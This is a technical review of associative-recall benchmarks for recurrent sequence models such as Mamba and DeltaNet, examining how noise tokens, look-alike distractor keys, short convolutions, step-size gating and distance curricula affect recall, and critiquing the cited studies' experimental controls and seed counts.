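The next table extends the calculation to other noise levels and to two stacked layers, whose filters together cover seven tokens and can span a gap of five noise tokens.

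| Noise probability | Pairs with three or more noise tokens inside | All 32 pairs in reach, one layer | All 32 pairs in reach, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 77% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 42% | 98% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 12% | 88% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.4% | 60% |

All the models in Tasklets have at least two layers, and Mamba and Mamba-2 have four, so the 42% isn't a ceiling on their scores. Gaps too wide for four such filters to span would be extremely rare at 30% noise.

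A filter that reaches back to the key still has the same weights at every position, so it can't take the key from one token back for one pair and three tokens back for the next. It has to blend all the positions that might hold the key. Suppose a filter gives the three previous tokens weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, from nearest to farthest, and the model has learned to produce zero key vectors for values and noise. In "k1 v1 k2 v2", the key vector at v2 is then k2 plus a tenth of k1, so the model stores v2 mostly under k2 and slightly under k1. In "k2 n n v2", the key vector at v2 is only a tenth of k2, so the model stores the pair at a tenth of its proper strength unless it adjusts the write.

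That weak write is the more harmful of the two. With the additive rule, random 32-dimensional keys and 44 other pairs at full strength, the right value would score about 0.1 at readout, while wrong values would typically score about 0.2 above or below zero, so the model couldn't pick out the right value even though it is in memory. DeltaNet avoids this problem in Tasklets because it rescales every key vector to length one, which turns a tenth of k2 back into k2. The rescaling may partly explain why delta-rule models did well, although Zuhri and colleagues didn't test it separately.

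### Carrying a key across a wider gap

The lower recurrent layer can hold the latest key in its state instead of relying on its filter, much as a network in the flip-flop task holds the latest bit. It writes each key strongly and ignores noise, so the key is still available when the value arrives. The next layer then receives the key and value together and stores the pair. This works for a gap of any length as long as the lower layer recognises noise, and that layer needs room for only one key at a time.

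Connecting a key to its value across noise tokens uses up a layer. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) shows how well one layer can do when pairs are intact. Its task requires a model to recall 128 associations, with 32 pairs in each of four contexts and a different value for the same key in each context. Given a large enough state, almost all the recurrent models tested came close to solving the task with a single layer, while a transformer needed two. The transformer must first bring the key's identity to the value's position before a later layer can match it with a question. A recurrent model may need a second layer for much the same reason when there is noise inside the pairs.

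Attention has no fixed limit on how far back it can reach, but it too must adapt to noise. In clean text, its lower layer can always attend to the previous token. When noise can separate a key from its value, that layer must instead attend to the most recent key, which it has to identify by token content as well as position. The plain transformer in Tasklets has no short convolution, so it must learn this through its attention weights.

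Noise inside pairs or between them can also make it harder to tell keys from values. MAD gives keys and values separate vocabularies, so a model can identify a token's role from the token itself. Some of the illustrations in Tasklets use the same digit as a key in one place and a value in another. When the two roles share tokens, a model can still tell them apart by position in clean text, because keys come at odd positions and values at even ones. A single noise token reverses that pattern for everything after it. The model could count only the tokens that aren't noise, but models are known to be weak at this kind of counting. In the same benchmark, the linear recurrent models and the attention models scored near zero on keeping a running sum modulo 10, a related but harder task than telling odd from even. A model could avoid counting by storing which token follows each token, whatever its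 role, but that would roughly double the number of links in memory.

### Are the families really comparable?

Zuhri and colleagues suggest that delta-rule models outperform diagonal ones because the delta rule can directly store and manage associations between keys and values. That fits the theory, but the two families also differ in their use of short convolutions. All six delta-rule models in the comparison have one. Among the ten diagonal models, the configuration table lists one only for Mamba, Mamba-2 and MesaNet (which reads its memory by least-squares regression). It explicitly marks GLA and RetNet (an older design with a fixed decay) as having none.

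A short convolution joins neighbouring tokens, so its absence should hurt recall even without noise. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* notes the same difference in its MQAR comparison, where DeltaNet and Mamba use convolutions and GLA doesn't. The family ranking is therefore weak evidence about the delta rule itself. A fairer test would add the same convolution to every model, or remove it from all of them, and then insert the noise.

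The models also differ in number of layers and state size. Mamba has four layers with 2,048 state numbers each, for twice DeltaNet's total. GLA has two layers with 1,024 each. A larger total state isn't always an advantage, because a pair must fit into whichever layer stores it, and several layers may do preparatory work instead.

Training adds more uncertainty. Each design was trained once at each of three learning rates, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, all with the same random seed, and the reported score comes from the run with the lowest validation loss. A design whose best rate falls between these, such as 0.003, may look worse than it is. Training runs that differ only in their seed can also produce very different scores, so a gap between two designs may be luck. A pattern across a whole family of designs is more believable, at least as a description of these small models.

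The studies also differ in their aims. The 2026 study of state mixing reports the best of five seeds for plain recall, which shows whether a design can learn the task at all. Estimating how often an ordinary training run will succeed would require the results from all five seeds.

### Noise the model has seen before

In both MAD and Tasklets, noise tokens come from their own vocabulary. Poli and colleagues acknowledge that the model must therefore also remember which tokens are noise. This is easy to learn, because each of the 16 noise tokens appears about 20,000 times in MAD's baseline training set, and the model goes through the set 200 times. By the end of training, it has seen each noise token about four million times and has never needed to remember it. A high score therefore shows that the model can ignore tokens it has learned to ignore, which is a much weaker ability than ignoring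 irrelevant text that is unfamiliar.

The filler in MQAR also varies. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) describes a version in which the same noise token fills every position that holds neither a pair nor a question. *DART* (2026) follows a harder version from the Mamba-2 work, which fills those positions with random vocabulary tokens so that the model can't rely on blank filler.

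*Write What Matters* (2026) offers a way to tell poor filtering from an overfull memory. Each token in its context contains a complete fact, key and value together, so noise can't split a pair. In one of its tasks, only a quarter of the tokens are facts, and the rest are filler with keys from a separate range. The models are trained on 32 facts among 128 tokens and tested on up to 256 facts among 1,024 tokens. The study uses both the model's learned write gate and an oracle gate, which is given the true type of every token and writes only the facts. If a model fails with the learned gate but succeeds with the oracle, the cause is poor filtering. If it fails with both, either the memory can't hold that many facts or the model can't read them out properly.

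The same control would be useful in a test with noise inside pairs, but it would have to do more than block writes from noise tokens. Even if an oracle blocked every such write, the key and value would still be several positions apart, and the model would have to link them.

*Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) decides what to write by treating each token as an uncertain measurement and computing how much confidence to place in it. A token with zero confidence adds nothing to the state, so the model could learn to discount noise. However, its decay is a learned constant that doesn't depend on the token, so stored content keeps fading during a run of noise even if every noise token gets zero confidence. Mamba can slow both the writing and the fading by choosing a small step size.

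## Keys that share tokens: the Mamba noise-injection test of 2024

In MAD and Tasklets, a model can recognise noise from the token alone. An October 2024 experiment by You and colleagues removed that clue. Its noise consists of look-alike distractors, which are extra key-value pairs whose keys share a token with the real keys. To answer correctly, a model has to compare whole keys.

The test focused mainly on the 130-million-parameter version of the original Mamba, trained on the recall task itself. It compared Mamba with three models of similar size: Pythia, which uses attention; Hyena; and RWKV, a recurrent model related to linear attention. The version of the paper that You and colleagues published in July 2025 keeps the main scores and adds several tests.

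### Two-token keys

In the paper's notation, K1V1 is standard MQAR, with one-token keys and values, and K2V2 has two-token keys and values. Each K2V2 pair consists of a separator, two key tokens, a different separator, two value tokens and a closing separator. An answer counts as correct only if every token of the value is right. The vocabulary has 20,000 tokens.

The noisy version, K2V2\*, adds as many distractor pairs as there are real ones. If the key "a m" has the value "p q", a distractor might pair the key "b m" with the value "r s". When shown "a m", the model must still return "p q". The two keys differ in their first token, so there is only one right answer.

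The models trained on ordinary K2V2, where two keys rarely share a last token. If 32 keys have last tokens chosen at random from 20,000, only about 2.5% of sequences contain two keys with the same last token. The models therefore rarely needed the first token to tell keys apart during training.

| Model | K2V2 | K2V2\* | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 99.99 | 99.99 | 0 |
| RWKV | 85.99 | 72.62 | −13.37 |
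| Hyena | 77.62 | 65.92 | −11.70 |
| Mamba | 99.98 | 66.01 | −33.97 |

Pythia's score shows that a model with the same training can solve the noisy task. Mamba's score fell the most, though it started far above those of the other two models without attention and ended level with Hyena's. You et al. conclude that Mamba is more susceptible to noise, probably because it relies on part of the key.

Mamba's accuracy stayed above 90% with four pairs but fell sharply as the number rose towards 32. The result at four pairs rules out the simplest version of the paper's explanation, that Mamba used only the last token of each key. If it had, at least two values would have matched every question, and it would have scored about 50% at best. Mamba must therefore have used the first token to some extent.

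The distractors also double the number of pairs in memory, and adding pairs lowers Mamba's accuracy even without shared tokens. In a separate test on 4,000-token sequences, You and colleagues measured 90% accuracy with four pairs, 38.75% with 32 and 8.91% with 64. Those sequences were about eight times longer than the ones in training, so the figures don't apply directly to K2V2\*. K2V2\* still needs a control that adds the same number of pairs with unrelated keys, and the paper reports none.

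The scoring also makes the size of the effect somewhat uncertain. According to the appendix, a case is correct only if the model gets all its key-value pairs right. If that rule applied to whole sequences, a score of 66% with 16 questions would mean that about 97% of individual answers were right.

### The position test

You et al. (2024) attribute the drop to "local pattern shortcuts", simple cues that are enough in training, such as the position of the pairs or the last token of a key. Their main evidence is that Mamba's score fell from 99.72 to 15.44 when the pairs were moved from the start, where they had been in training, to the end.

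"The end" here means the end of the first half of the sequence, because the questions come in the second half. So the pairs were closer to the questions than in the standard layout, with less noise after them. This should have helped if decay were the problem. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) predicts such an advantage for late keys when strongly gated models process longer inputs than they were trained on. The fall to 15.44 must therefore come from what the model learned to store or read.

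The score dropped less when Mamba was trained with pairs at the end and tested with pairs at the start. This model scored 99.35 with pairs at the end, 82.64 with pairs at the start and 54.08 with scattered pairs. You et al. point out that the start and end layouts are identical when the pairs fill the whole first half, so this model had also seen pairs at early positions.

The failure occurs at several model sizes. When the pairs moved to the end, Mamba models with 13.8 million, 370 million and 1.4 billion parameters scored 17.48, 18.66 and 21.21, while Pythia still scored 93.75. The Mamba scores rise slightly with size, although You et al. suggest that the shortcut may get stronger in larger models.

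The results for Hyena and RWKV don't show whether the shortcut is special to Mamba. Both models scored below 5% with moved pairs and when they were trained and tested on scattered pairs. You et al. take the lack of a gap between familiar and unfamiliar layouts as a sign that these models don't have the positional shortcut. But a model that fails on both layouts would show no gap whether or not it had the shortcut.

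If the random filler comes from the same vocabulary as the pairs, only position distinguishes a pair from filler in the standard layout. Storing the start and ignoring the rest is then the best use of a small memory, and calling this a shortcut makes it sound like poor learning. Mamba solved the task it was given, but its solution doesn't work for other layouts.

### One key with four values

The other noise test, K1V1\*, places the same key in each quarter of the first half, each time with a different value. It then queries the key and counts any of the four values as correct, so it measures which value a model tends to return and can't reveal a memory error.

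Mamba mostly returned the value from the first quarter when it was trained with pairs at the start, and the value from the last quarter when it was trained with pairs at the end. In the first case, the oldest value survived three later pairs with the same key, so later values don't automatically replace earlier ones in Mamba. Most likely, the model had learned to ignore the later positions and so wrote those pairs weakly.

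*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) describes a similar test that does have a right answer. Distractor pairs reuse the stored keys with new random values, and the correct answer is always the first value. The best guessing strategy based on position alone scores about 26%, which gives a baseline for judging failures. Every recurrent design compared in the study solved all settings when the state was large enough, so the designs differed only when the state was small.

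### The attention-like matrix

To find out where Mamba was looking, You and colleagues rewrote its recurrence as a table of weights. Unrolling the update turns the output at position i into a weighted sum of the inputs at all positions j up to i, with the weights

α_ij = C_i (Ā_{j+1} ⋯ Ā_i) B̄_j

B̄_j is the write vector for token j, scaled by that token's step size, each Ā is the decay at one later token, and C_i is the read vector at position i. A large α_ij means the output at i depends heavily on position j, like a large attention weight in a transformer, but the α values can be negative and needn't add to one.

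Many layers had their weight near the diagonal, so each position drew mainly on itself and its close neighbours. The researchers examined layer 22 because it singled out the key-value pairs. In the model trained with pairs at the start of the sequence, layer 22's largest weights stayed there even when the pairs were elsewhere.

This agrees with the position test, but it doesn't show which step fails. A low weight on a moved pair could come from a weak write or from a read vector that doesn't match it. By layer 22 the inputs also carry information from earlier tokens, so a weight on position 5 isn't necessarily a weight on the token at position 5. A direct test would raise the step size for the moved pairs and check whether accuracy recovers.

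### Do the models use both key tokens?

The n-gram test compares training and testing on keys and values of different lengths. You and colleagues added Pythia's results in the published version.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1V1 | K2V2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| K1V2 | K2V2 | 99.90 | 1.21 |
| K2V2 | K1V2 | 96.66 | 85.20 |
| K2V2 | K1V1 | 66.82 | 66.54 |

The zeros in the first row are little evidence about shortcuts, because a model trained on one-token values never had to produce a second token. The second row is the best evidence that Mamba relies on the last key token. Mamba trained with one-token keys handled two-token keys almost perfectly, as it would if it used only the token next to the separator. But the extra first token appears in both the stored pair and the question, so a model that blended it into the key could also succeed.

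The third row weakens the link between this habit and the noise result. Pythia trained on two-token keys still got 85.20% right when the first key token was missing, so it too could often answer from the last token alone. Yet distractors with the same last token didn't mislead it at all, so a model that can answer from part of a key can still use the full key when it needs to.

### What overlapping keys do to an additive memory

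Another possible explanation is interference, in which the model doesn't ignore the first token. *Test-time regression* (2025) shows that a short convolution can build the key for single-token recall by giving the current token a weight of zero and the previous one a weight of one. For a two-token key, the filter has to combine both tokens. In the K2V2 format, a four-token filter at the first value token is just long enough to cover that token, the separator and both key tokens.

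If the filter weights both key tokens equally, two keys that share their last token have an overlap of about 0.5, so reading one value also returns about half of the other. The next table gives a rough estimate of how well an additive memory without decay would recall values, assuming random 64-dimensional token and value vectors, keys rescaled to length one, and answers chosen from the stored values. In the paper's main text, all keys end in the same token, but the appendix could also mean that each real key shares its last token with one distractor. The table has a row for each design.

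| Shared last token | Weight of first key token, relative to the last | 8 pairs | 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among all keys | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Between each real key and one distractor | 1 | over 99% | 99% |
| Between each real key and one distractor | 0.3 | 94% | 68% |

The eight pairs correspond to four real pairs and four distractors. If all keys share a token, even a memory that uses both tokens equally recalls well with few pairs and fails with many. If each key has only one other key close to it, the same pattern appears when the filter gives the first token less weight. Mamba's curve fits a model that uses both tokens but builds keys that are too similar, though Mamba isn't a simple additive memory and the numbers depend on the choice of 64 dimensions. With 64 unrelated keys, the same additive memory would be right over 99% of the time.

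### A long convolution on the step size

You and colleagues trace the shortcuts to the step size and its four-token window. Their remedy, called global selection in 2024 and the global gate in 2025, adds a second convolution that covers a quarter of the sequence in the synthetic tests:

Δ_t = softplus(W_2 σ(W_1 s_t) ⊙ σ(l_t))

Here s_t is the output of the short convolution and l_t is the output of the long one. W_1 and W_2 are learned matrices, σ is a smooth activation function, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Softplus turns any number into a positive one. The formula keeps a token out of memory only when the product inside the brackets is strongly negative. A zero from the long convolution isn't enough, because softplus of zero is 0.69.

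The researchers compared this change with a larger state and with mimetic initialization, which *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) introduced to make state space layers behave like linear attention at the start of training. In the version You and colleagues built, the state initially hardly decays and each token's read and write vectors nearly match.

| Mamba version | K2V2\* | Pairs moved to the end | Scattered pairs, in training and test | K4V8, scattered |
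|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.01 | 15.44 | 80.98 | below 5 |
| Mimetic initialization | 80.37 | 16.11 | 82.57 | below 5 |
| Double state size | 78.90 | 40.22 | 88.57 | below 5 |
| Four times the state size | 57.11 | 35.89 | 96.92 | below 5 |
| Long convolution | 81.46 | 41.97 | 90.45 | 80.54 |

On K2V2\*, the long convolution beats mimetic initialization by only 1.1 points and a doubled state by 2.6. Mimetic initialization doesn't change which tokens the step size depends on, so most of the gain is possible without making the step size depend on more tokens. The long convolution doesn't solve the position problem either, since its score of 41.97 is still less than half of the score on the familiar layout.

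The drop to 57.11 with the largest state is surprising, because the same model did best on scattered pairs. You and colleagues suggest that a larger state may also take in irrelevant information when the model updates it poorly. An unlucky training run could also explain the drop. The researchers used one fixed random seed, 42, for the synthetic tasks. They repeated training with several seeds only for 13-million-parameter models on the position test, although they call Mamba's training highly unstable. For the model with the long convolution, those repeats average 26.33 on scattered pairs, while the table of model sizes gives 36.33. One figure may be a misprint. None of the K2V2\* scores comes with a measure of spread, so the order of the three best versions is weak evidence of which is best.

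Only the K4V8 task, with four-token keys and eight-token values, shows a clear difference between the long convolution and the alternatives. A four-token filter can't cover such a key and its value. The gap is larger when whole values are scored instead of single tokens. If errors were independent, 69% accuracy per token would give 5% per value, and 97% would give about 80%. In the example that You and colleagues print, the original Mamba gets the first four value tokens right and the last four wrong.

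Widening the short convolution also helped with moved pairs. In a small model, a 32-token filter scored 24.70, and the long convolution on the step size scored 23.21. According to You and colleagues, however, wider filters weren't enough for K4V8. The long convolution lowered accuracy on familiar tasks, with K1V1 falling from 99.95 to 96.62.

The long convolution improved recall in real text only slightly. In 790-million-parameter models, it raised accuracy from 6.72 to 8.17 on FDA and from 20.43 to 21.78 on SWDE, two tests of extracting information from documents. Pythia scored 62.96 on FDA and 66.14 on SWDE, but the modified Mamba beat it on SQuAD, a reading test, by 30.13 to 28.16.

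### The cost in memory

A long convolution conflicts with the fixed-size memory of a recurrent model because it needs every earlier input within its reach to produce the next output. The original Mamba stores 19 numbers per channel, 16 for its state and three for the latest inputs to its short filter. In the tests on real text, the long filter was as long as the input, and the models trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens. If the filter works channel by channel, each channel has to store up to 2,047 earlier inputs, which increases its memory about a hundredfold.

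You et al. acknowledge in their theoretical analysis that storage per step grows with sequence length. In practice, they limited the overhead by adding the long filter to only some layers. They measured the overhead during training but not during text generation. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 8,192 tokens, training speed fell by 12% and memory use rose from 53 to 63 gigabytes.

A fixed 64-token window would keep the memory constant, because each channel would hold 63 earlier inputs and 16 state numbers, 79 in total, however long the text became. In a small model, a window of this size raised accuracy on moved pairs from 12.07 to 18.12, about as much as any longer window did. The paper doesn't report whether such a window is enough for K2V2\*.

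### Evidence from later models

The K2V2\* scores come from an early Mamba with about 130 million parameters. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) used two pretrained Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, to test the idea that the step size lacks information from distant tokens. The models were given a name, then a phonebook, and had to find that person's number, so they could have ignored every other entry. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

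Yarden and colleagues then made the kind of intervention that the 2024 study lacked, copying the step sizes for the ten digits of the right number from a run with the marker into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level with the marker, and copying in the other direction removed the gain. Multiplying the ten step sizes by a suitable constant gave nearly perfect accuracy. Without the marker, it took nearly ten layers for a token's representation to show clearly that the token belonged to the right entry, and several more for the step sizes to reflect this. By then, some of the layers that mattered most for storing the number had already processed the token.

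This is strong evidence that a step size computed from local information can limit recall, even in models about 60 times larger than the one from 2024. It doesn't explain the K2V2\* result, because there the question comes after the pairs. Nothing in the text before the question shows which pair will be needed, so the model has to store the distractors too. A step size computed from more information could keep out filler, but it would still have no basis for storing "a m" and dropping "b m".

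Similar keys also impair recall in newer designs. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) presents a recurrent model with a large, sparsely accessed memory. With 200 pairs and the same kind of values, the model's accuracy was 30% when the keys were single letters and 3% when they were UUIDs, which are random identifiers. UUIDs are also longer than letters, so the comparison doesn't isolate similarity. For every type of key, models with more memory did better, and full attention did best.

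The closest successor to K2V2\* is a test in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026). The test's keys have several tokens and overlap in controlled ways, so one key may be the beginning of another. On the hardest level, two new state space designs outperformed Mamba, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 in small models. One of the new designs lets several independent values enter each part of the state and did best with two or four. Rochau doesn't isolate the cause of the gains, because they appeared in versions that also had write gates or different rotations of the state. In language models with about 500 million parameters, the wider versions didn't predict text any better.

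## Four pairs followed by noise: capacity, decay or training?

The distractors in the test by You and colleagues doubled the number of pairs, so part of Mamba's drop in accuracy may reflect a fuller memory. Julian Boesch and Andrew Wee tried to rule out this explanation in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a preprint from September 2026. They used only four pairs, far fewer than their best recurrent model could hold, and put noise between the pairs and the question. Every recurrent model failed, but one of the architectures later solved the same task when only its training was changed. Boesch and Wee call their results preliminary, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

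### The test

Each sequence contains four key-value pairs, a run of noise tokens in a similar format, and finally one of the four keys with a mask in place of its value. The model has to fill in the mask. There are 54 possible values, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 1.9%.

Boesch and Wee compared the noise test with plain recall, in which a model reads 8, 16 or 32 pairs, then answers questions about them without noise. The plain-recall models have one layer, about 29,000 parameters and a state of 1,024 numbers. The noise test uses two layers because no design, including attention, could solve it with one. RWKV-7, a newer relative of the RWKV model in the 2024 test, combines decay with a delta-style removal of old values.

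| Design | 32 pairs, no noise | 4 pairs and noise, 64 tokens | 128 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet with short convolution | 98.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| RWKV-7 without short convolution | 65.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Mamba-2 | 59.2% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Attention | not reported | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All 45 recurrent runs scored between 1.4% and 2.3%. Picking any of the four stored values would score 25%, so these models hadn't learned even to answer with a stored value.

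### A memory with room to spare

In plain recall, accuracy falls gradually as pairs are added. Gated DeltaNet without a short convolution scored 100% with 8 pairs, 97.0% with 16 and 44.6% with 32 in the first three runs. Boesch and Wee argue that a capacity limit causes this kind of gradual decline, whereas four pairs and some noise produced total failure at once. The argument is strongest for Gated DeltaNet with the convolution, the only one of the three recurrent designs that recalled 32 pairs almost perfectly, but the other two also recalled 8 pairs without error.

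The noise could still fill the memory if the model stored it, but 64 noise tokens take up only about as much space as 25 pairs. With the four real pairs, a model that stored everything would hold the equivalent of about 29 pairs, fewer than the 32 that Gated DeltaNet recalled with 98.3% accuracy. Gated DeltaNet may therefore not have needed to filter out the noise at this length.

Boesch and Wee reject decay as the explanation because it should lower accuracy more as the distance grows. Accuracy was already at chance at 64 tokens, a length used in training, and was still at chance at 256. They conclude that the models never learned the pairing.

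### Learning what to keep out

Boesch and Wee argue that training gives the model almost no signal about which tokens to store, and that noise overwrites the pairs before the question arrives. The model has to learn to store the pairs and ignore the noise, but only the one masked answer at the end of each sequence counts towards the training error.

The two skills also depend on each other. Keeping noise out doesn't reduce the error until the model can match a question with a stored key, and learning to match is hard while noise swamps the stored keys.

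A distance curriculum avoids this by including easier examples. For each training batch, Boesch and Wee drew the distance between the pairs and the question at random, between zero and the maximum, and always tested at the maximum. When the question comes straight after the pairs, the model can learn to match keys with little interference. Training at slightly longer distances then rewards it for writing less noise.

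With this training, a model that had scored 2.1% reached 100%. One such run shows that the architecture can solve the task, but not how often training will succeed. The next table gives the number of runs that exceeded 80% accuracy. The first four rows are for Gated DeltaNet with a short convolution.

| Sequence length | Distances in training | Answers that count per sequence | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
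| 64 | Always the maximum | 1 | 0 of 5 |
| 64 | Always the maximum | 4 | 1 of 10 |
| 64 | Random | 1 | 7 of 10 |
| 64 | Random | 4 | 6 of 10 |
| 256 | Random | varied setups | 0 of 9 |
| 256 | Growing on a fixed schedule | not stated | 4 of 5 |
| 512 | Growing on a fixed schedule | not stated | 0 of 6 |
| 512 | Growing only while accuracy holds | not stated | 6 of 6 |

The preprint's main comparison is 7 of 10 against 1 of 10, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02). The two groups differ in the number of answers as well as the distances, but the difference in answers makes the result more convincing because the less successful group had more to learn from, with four per sequence.

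The table also weakens part of the original explanation. If the shortage of supervised answers were the main problem, four answers should have helped much more than they did. Boesch and Wee acknowledge this and conclude that recall depends on whether training covers the full range of distances.

That would help explain why Mamba did well on standard MQAR in the 2024 study, even with noise after the pairs. In that layout, the keys reappear at random later positions, so training includes short distances from the start. The Mamba model was also thousands of times larger, so the comparison is only suggestive.

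Most of the runs at 64 tokens used models that read the sequence in both directions, which is possible when the task is to fill in a masked token. Ordinary language models read only forwards. A forward-only version succeeded in 5 of 10 runs with random distances and four answers, compared with 6 of 10 for the two-way version, so the remedy doesn't seem to depend on reading backwards.

### Schedules that wait for the model

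At 256 tokens, training on purely random distances no longer worked, even with a wider model or four times as many training steps. A schedule that started with short distances and lengthened them over time succeeded in 4 of 5 runs at 256 tokens, but in none at 512.

Boesch and Wee then made the schedule depend on the model's progress. The maximum distance never shrank, and it grew only while a running estimate of accuracy stayed above 60%. All six runs succeeded, with a mean accuracy of 95.4%. If the two schedules were equally good, a result favouring the second this strongly would occur about once in 900 experiments.

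The fixed schedule probably failed because it moved to longer distances before the model had learned the short ones. After that, the model trained mostly on examples as hard as those on which training had originally failed. The result at 512 tokens therefore concerns the schedule and doesn't show a limit of the architecture. Boesch and Wee leave open whether the better schedule might still fail on longer sequences.

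*An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning* (2018) had already compared several training schedules on associative recall. Only prediction gain, which favours the material on which the network is currently improving most, brought the error close to zero. Even the network trained this way made large errors on sequences of 16 items, which were longer than those it was trained on.

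### Noise that reuses the stored keys

Plain noise in this test uses keys that don't appear in the stored pairs, so a model can learn to reject it token by token. In the look-alike version from the previous section, the noise reuses the stored keys, and only the first value given for each key is correct.

The delta rule normally replaces the first value when its key returns. To succeed, a forward-only model has to detect that the key already has a value and block the new write. Boesch and Wee found that such a model could do this, with a best run of 84%. They suggest that the lower layer tracks which keys have occurred and the upper layer uses this information to block writes for repeated keys, but they haven't tested this directly. One-layer models never got above 7%, which fits this explanation.

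With random distances and 64 tokens, the two-way model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the forward-only model in 1 of 10. Their mean accuracies were 38% and 30%. A model can reach about 26% using position alone, so a middling score here is little evidence of recall. When the distances grew gradually, each model succeeded in 9 of 10 runs. Without the short convolution, no run succeeded under either schedule.

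A layer can reject a repeated key only after a lower layer has recognised it. Yarden and colleagues found a similar delay in pretrained Mamba-2 models, where information about relevance reached the step sizes too late. They also trained simple classifiers to read a fact about the target person from the recurrent state. When a marker preceded the target entry, the classifiers did better and succeeded in earlier layers, which suggests that the unmarked fact was poorly stored. This delay can't explain the failure on plain noise, because a layer can identify a noise token from the token alone.

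### How much depends on the random seed

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can score 6% and 100% on this task. An average over such runs is far from almost every run's score, so Boesch and Wee count successful runs instead. With ten runs per condition, even a difference of three successes to one could easily be due to chance.

In the preprint's first three seeds, decay seemed to lower the delta-rule model's plain recall by 32 points. After 20 seeds, recall averaged 56.1% without decay and 51.8% with it, a difference well within chance. The preprint's closing discussion still gives the 32-point figure.

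Attention also fails in some runs once the distances vary. A version with rotary position encoding, which depends on relative position, succeeded in 6 of 10 runs at 64 tokens. A version that learned a separate vector for each absolute position failed in all five runs, although it had solved the task perfectly when the pairs stayed in place.

These results are a further reason for caution about the Tasklets ranking and the 2024 noise test, which relied mainly on one seed.

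### From toy models to 8 billion parameters

*DreamingGoose* (Boesch, Wee and Stranzl, 2026) tried the distance curriculum on much larger models. It started from two Qwen3 language models, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, and replaced every attention layer with a gated delta rule layer. The converted models process text in both directions and learn to fill in masked tokens. This preprint is also preliminary and not peer reviewed.

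The original models scored between 34% and 58% on a short recall test without noise. The converted models scored zero, and further training on ordinary text didn't help. The researchers then mixed recall exercises into the training. The final test placed up to 160 tokens of real text between the pairs and the question.

With a fixed schedule, only one of three 1.7-billion-parameter runs learned to recall, and its average accuracy was 55%. When the schedule advanced only once accuracy was high enough, the same three seeds reached 97%, 98% and 97%. At 8 billion parameters, two of three runs succeeded, with averages of 90% and 78%.

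In the two successful larger runs, accuracy stayed near zero for thousands of steps and then rose within about a thousand, starting at about 6,500 steps in one run and 11,000 in the other. The third run had shown no rise when its training ended at 16,000 steps, so it may have needed more time. The same may be true of some toy models that failed in the tests at 64 tokens, where training lasted about 3,000 steps. Part of the curriculum's benefit may therefore be that models learn sooner.

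A more serious limitation is that every successful model scored zero when the keys and values were tokens that had never appeared in a recall exercise. Memorised pairings can't be the reason, because Boesch and colleagues trained one model with fresh pairings of 128 tokens in every batch, and it also learned to recall only those tokens.

The models may have learned to store certain tokens and treat all others as noise, which would work well in training because most tokens outside the exercises' small vocabulary were noise. They may also have learned to answer only with familiar values. In either case, they learned something much narrower than recall from ordinary text, where any name or number may matter later.

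### What the short convolution contributes

The Tasklets comparison couldn't separate the effect of the delta rule from that of the short convolution. Boesch and Wee separated them in plain recall. With 32 pairs, adding a four-token convolution raised recall from 51.8% to 98.3% in Gated DeltaNet and from 15.1% to 59.2% in their version of Mamba-2. The convolution doesn't enlarge the recurrent state, so state size can't explain these gains.

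The convolution also reduced the advantage of the delta-style update. Without a convolution, RWKV-7 scored 65.3% with its delta-style term and 39.0% without it. Adding the convolution raised these scores to 99.2% and 95.8%. Much of the difference between model families in earlier comparisons may therefore come from this small convolution. At a width of 128, where the state is much larger, every design solved plain recall.

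Part of the convolution's benefit depends on the learning rate, the size of each training update. With a better learning rate, Gated DeltaNet reached 87.0% without the convolution and 99.9% with it, which reduces the gain from about 47 points to 13. Mamba-2 without the convolution did not exceed 17.2% at any of the three rates Boesch and Wee tried. Their version of Mamba-2 learns less well than the official one, which scored 86.7% at the same state size and 95.5% after tuning. The exact size of the gain for Mamba-2 is therefore uncertain.

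In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Destiny Okpekpe and Antonio Orvieto found no such dependence in the original Mamba. Their one-layer model scored 99% on MQAR with the convolution and 98% without it. Their models and tasks differ from those of Boesch and Wee, but they also tuned more extensively. Over more than 3,000 training runs, they found that Mamba often works only within a narrow range of learning rates, which the three rates Boesch and Wee tried could easily have missed.

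### Is it the learning rate?

Okpekpe and Orvieto argue more broadly that poor training explains much of what looks like a limit of recurrent models. Attention worked on MQAR across a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly at a few. Arora and colleagues had tested more widely spaced rates, and a finer search greatly improved Mamba's results on long sequences.

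Memory size can still matter under their account. On a copying task, a 24-layer Mamba model scored 16%, while one with 12 wider layers and the same 150 million parameters scored 100%. Recurrent models gained more from wider layers, which have larger states, than from additional layers.

If learning is the obstacle, a change in training should fix the failure without any change to the architecture, and the curriculum did this. But Boesch and Wee don't report a search over learning rates for the noise test with a fixed distance. A better learning rate alone might have fixed some of those runs, in which case varying the distance would be one of several possible fixes.

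Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that decay causes the instability by shrinking the training signal as it travels back through the sequence. In their tests, DeltaNet, which has no decay, tolerated different learning rates about as well as attention did. Boesch and Wee didn't find the same advantage in their plain-recall runs. Across 20 seeds, recall ranged from 9% to 93% for DeltaNet without decay and from 30% to 80% for the version with decay. Both findings may be right, because Boesch and Wee's models lacked the convolution and used a single learning rate.

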